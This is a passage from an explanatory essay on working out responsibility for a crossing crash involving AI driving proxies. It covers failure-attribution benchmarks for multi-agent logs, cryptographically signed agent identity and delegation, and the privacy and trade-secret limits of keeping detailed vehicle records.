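A vehicle recorder that records the car's braking but not its prediction or policy is much like a log of outputs. These results are a good reason to require recorders to store more, although the investigator still missed two-thirds of the steps when it had all the data.

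Stronger language models alone do not solve the problem. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several recent commercial models on Who&When logs. The best model found the step responsible for the failure in 52.4% of short logs and 39.3% of long ones. The percentages suggest that the test included only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log changes a score by almost four percentage points.

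Zheng and colleagues also looked inside smaller models. With the best prompt, Qwen 7B found 14.3% of the steps in short logs, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity found 47.6%. They conclude that models contain information about failures that does not appear in their output. The classifier was trained on labelled failures, though, which may account for some of the difference.

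### Why these results may not carry over to traffic

Agents in Who&When act one at a time and leave a shared log. At the crossing, the cyclist, the car and the van moved at the same time, and two of them left no log. The software agents also worked towards the same answer, whereas the passenger and the delivery company had different aims.

The benchmarks also accept only one answer, and they use different rules to choose it. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues look for the point when failure became inevitable, so if one agent invents a fact and another fails to check it as required, they hold the checker responsible. At the crossing, Zhang and colleagues' rule could select the passenger's assertive setting, if that counts as a mistake, while Chen and colleagues' rule would probably select the van driver's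 failure to brake in time. A system could score perfectly on either benchmark without helping to choose between these answers.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether an agent introduced an error or passed on one it received. In the paper's example, one agent correctly works out that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Adding these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four sets of failures where the effect was measured. An investigator could use the same check on an agreement between proxies to find out whether the robot sent the wrong waiting time or the car misread the right one.

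### Proving who authorised a proxy

The passenger might deny that she chose the assertive setting, or the delivery company might deny that the robot was its own. Cryptographic signatures could settle these disputes. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose identifying a software agent in four ways:

- a fingerprint of its model and where the model came from;
- a record of how it normally behaves, to detect a secretly substituted model;
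- a cryptographic identity, which it proves with a private key;
- a signed delegation that links it to a responsible person for a limited time.

The proposal's formal guarantees cover tampering, impersonation and the expiry of an agent's authority, provided that standard cryptography is secure. The proposal was developed mainly for agents that trade or move money. A traffic proxy that keeps learning from its user would be harder to fingerprint, because every update could change the model.

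At the crossing, such records, including a valid signature on the delegation policy, could prove that the passenger had authorised the car's proxy and that the robot's promise came from the delivery company. They could not show that she understood the setting, that the setting made the car approach faster, or what caused the crash.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The records that would make an attribution easier to check also contain a lot of personal information. The passenger's log could reveal where she travels and how impatient she is. The car's images would include the cyclist and anyone else on the street, none of whom agreed to be recorded.

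Companies also have reasons for secrecy. A planner may have been expensive to develop, and a rival that knew how readily a car gives way could program its own proxies to drive more assertively around it. But a company that controls all the evidence can choose what to reveal, as Cruise did after its San Francisco crash.

Most disputes should not require publishing everything. Cars could overwrite detailed records after a short time unless there was a crash or a near miss. An independent laboratory could then rerun the planner with one input replaced and report only whether the decision changed. The model fingerprint that Ramil and colleagues propose would help the laboratory confirm that the company had supplied the software that was in the car. Their kind of signed credential also consists of separate claims, so the passenger could prove which setting she had chosen without revealing her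 other preferences.

This arrangement would cost money and depend on the laboratory being independent. It would also favour whoever chose the questions, so the cyclist and the van driver should be able to submit their own. The cyclist does not need to see the company's code or the passenger's travel history to find out whether the car would have slowed in time under a cautious setting.
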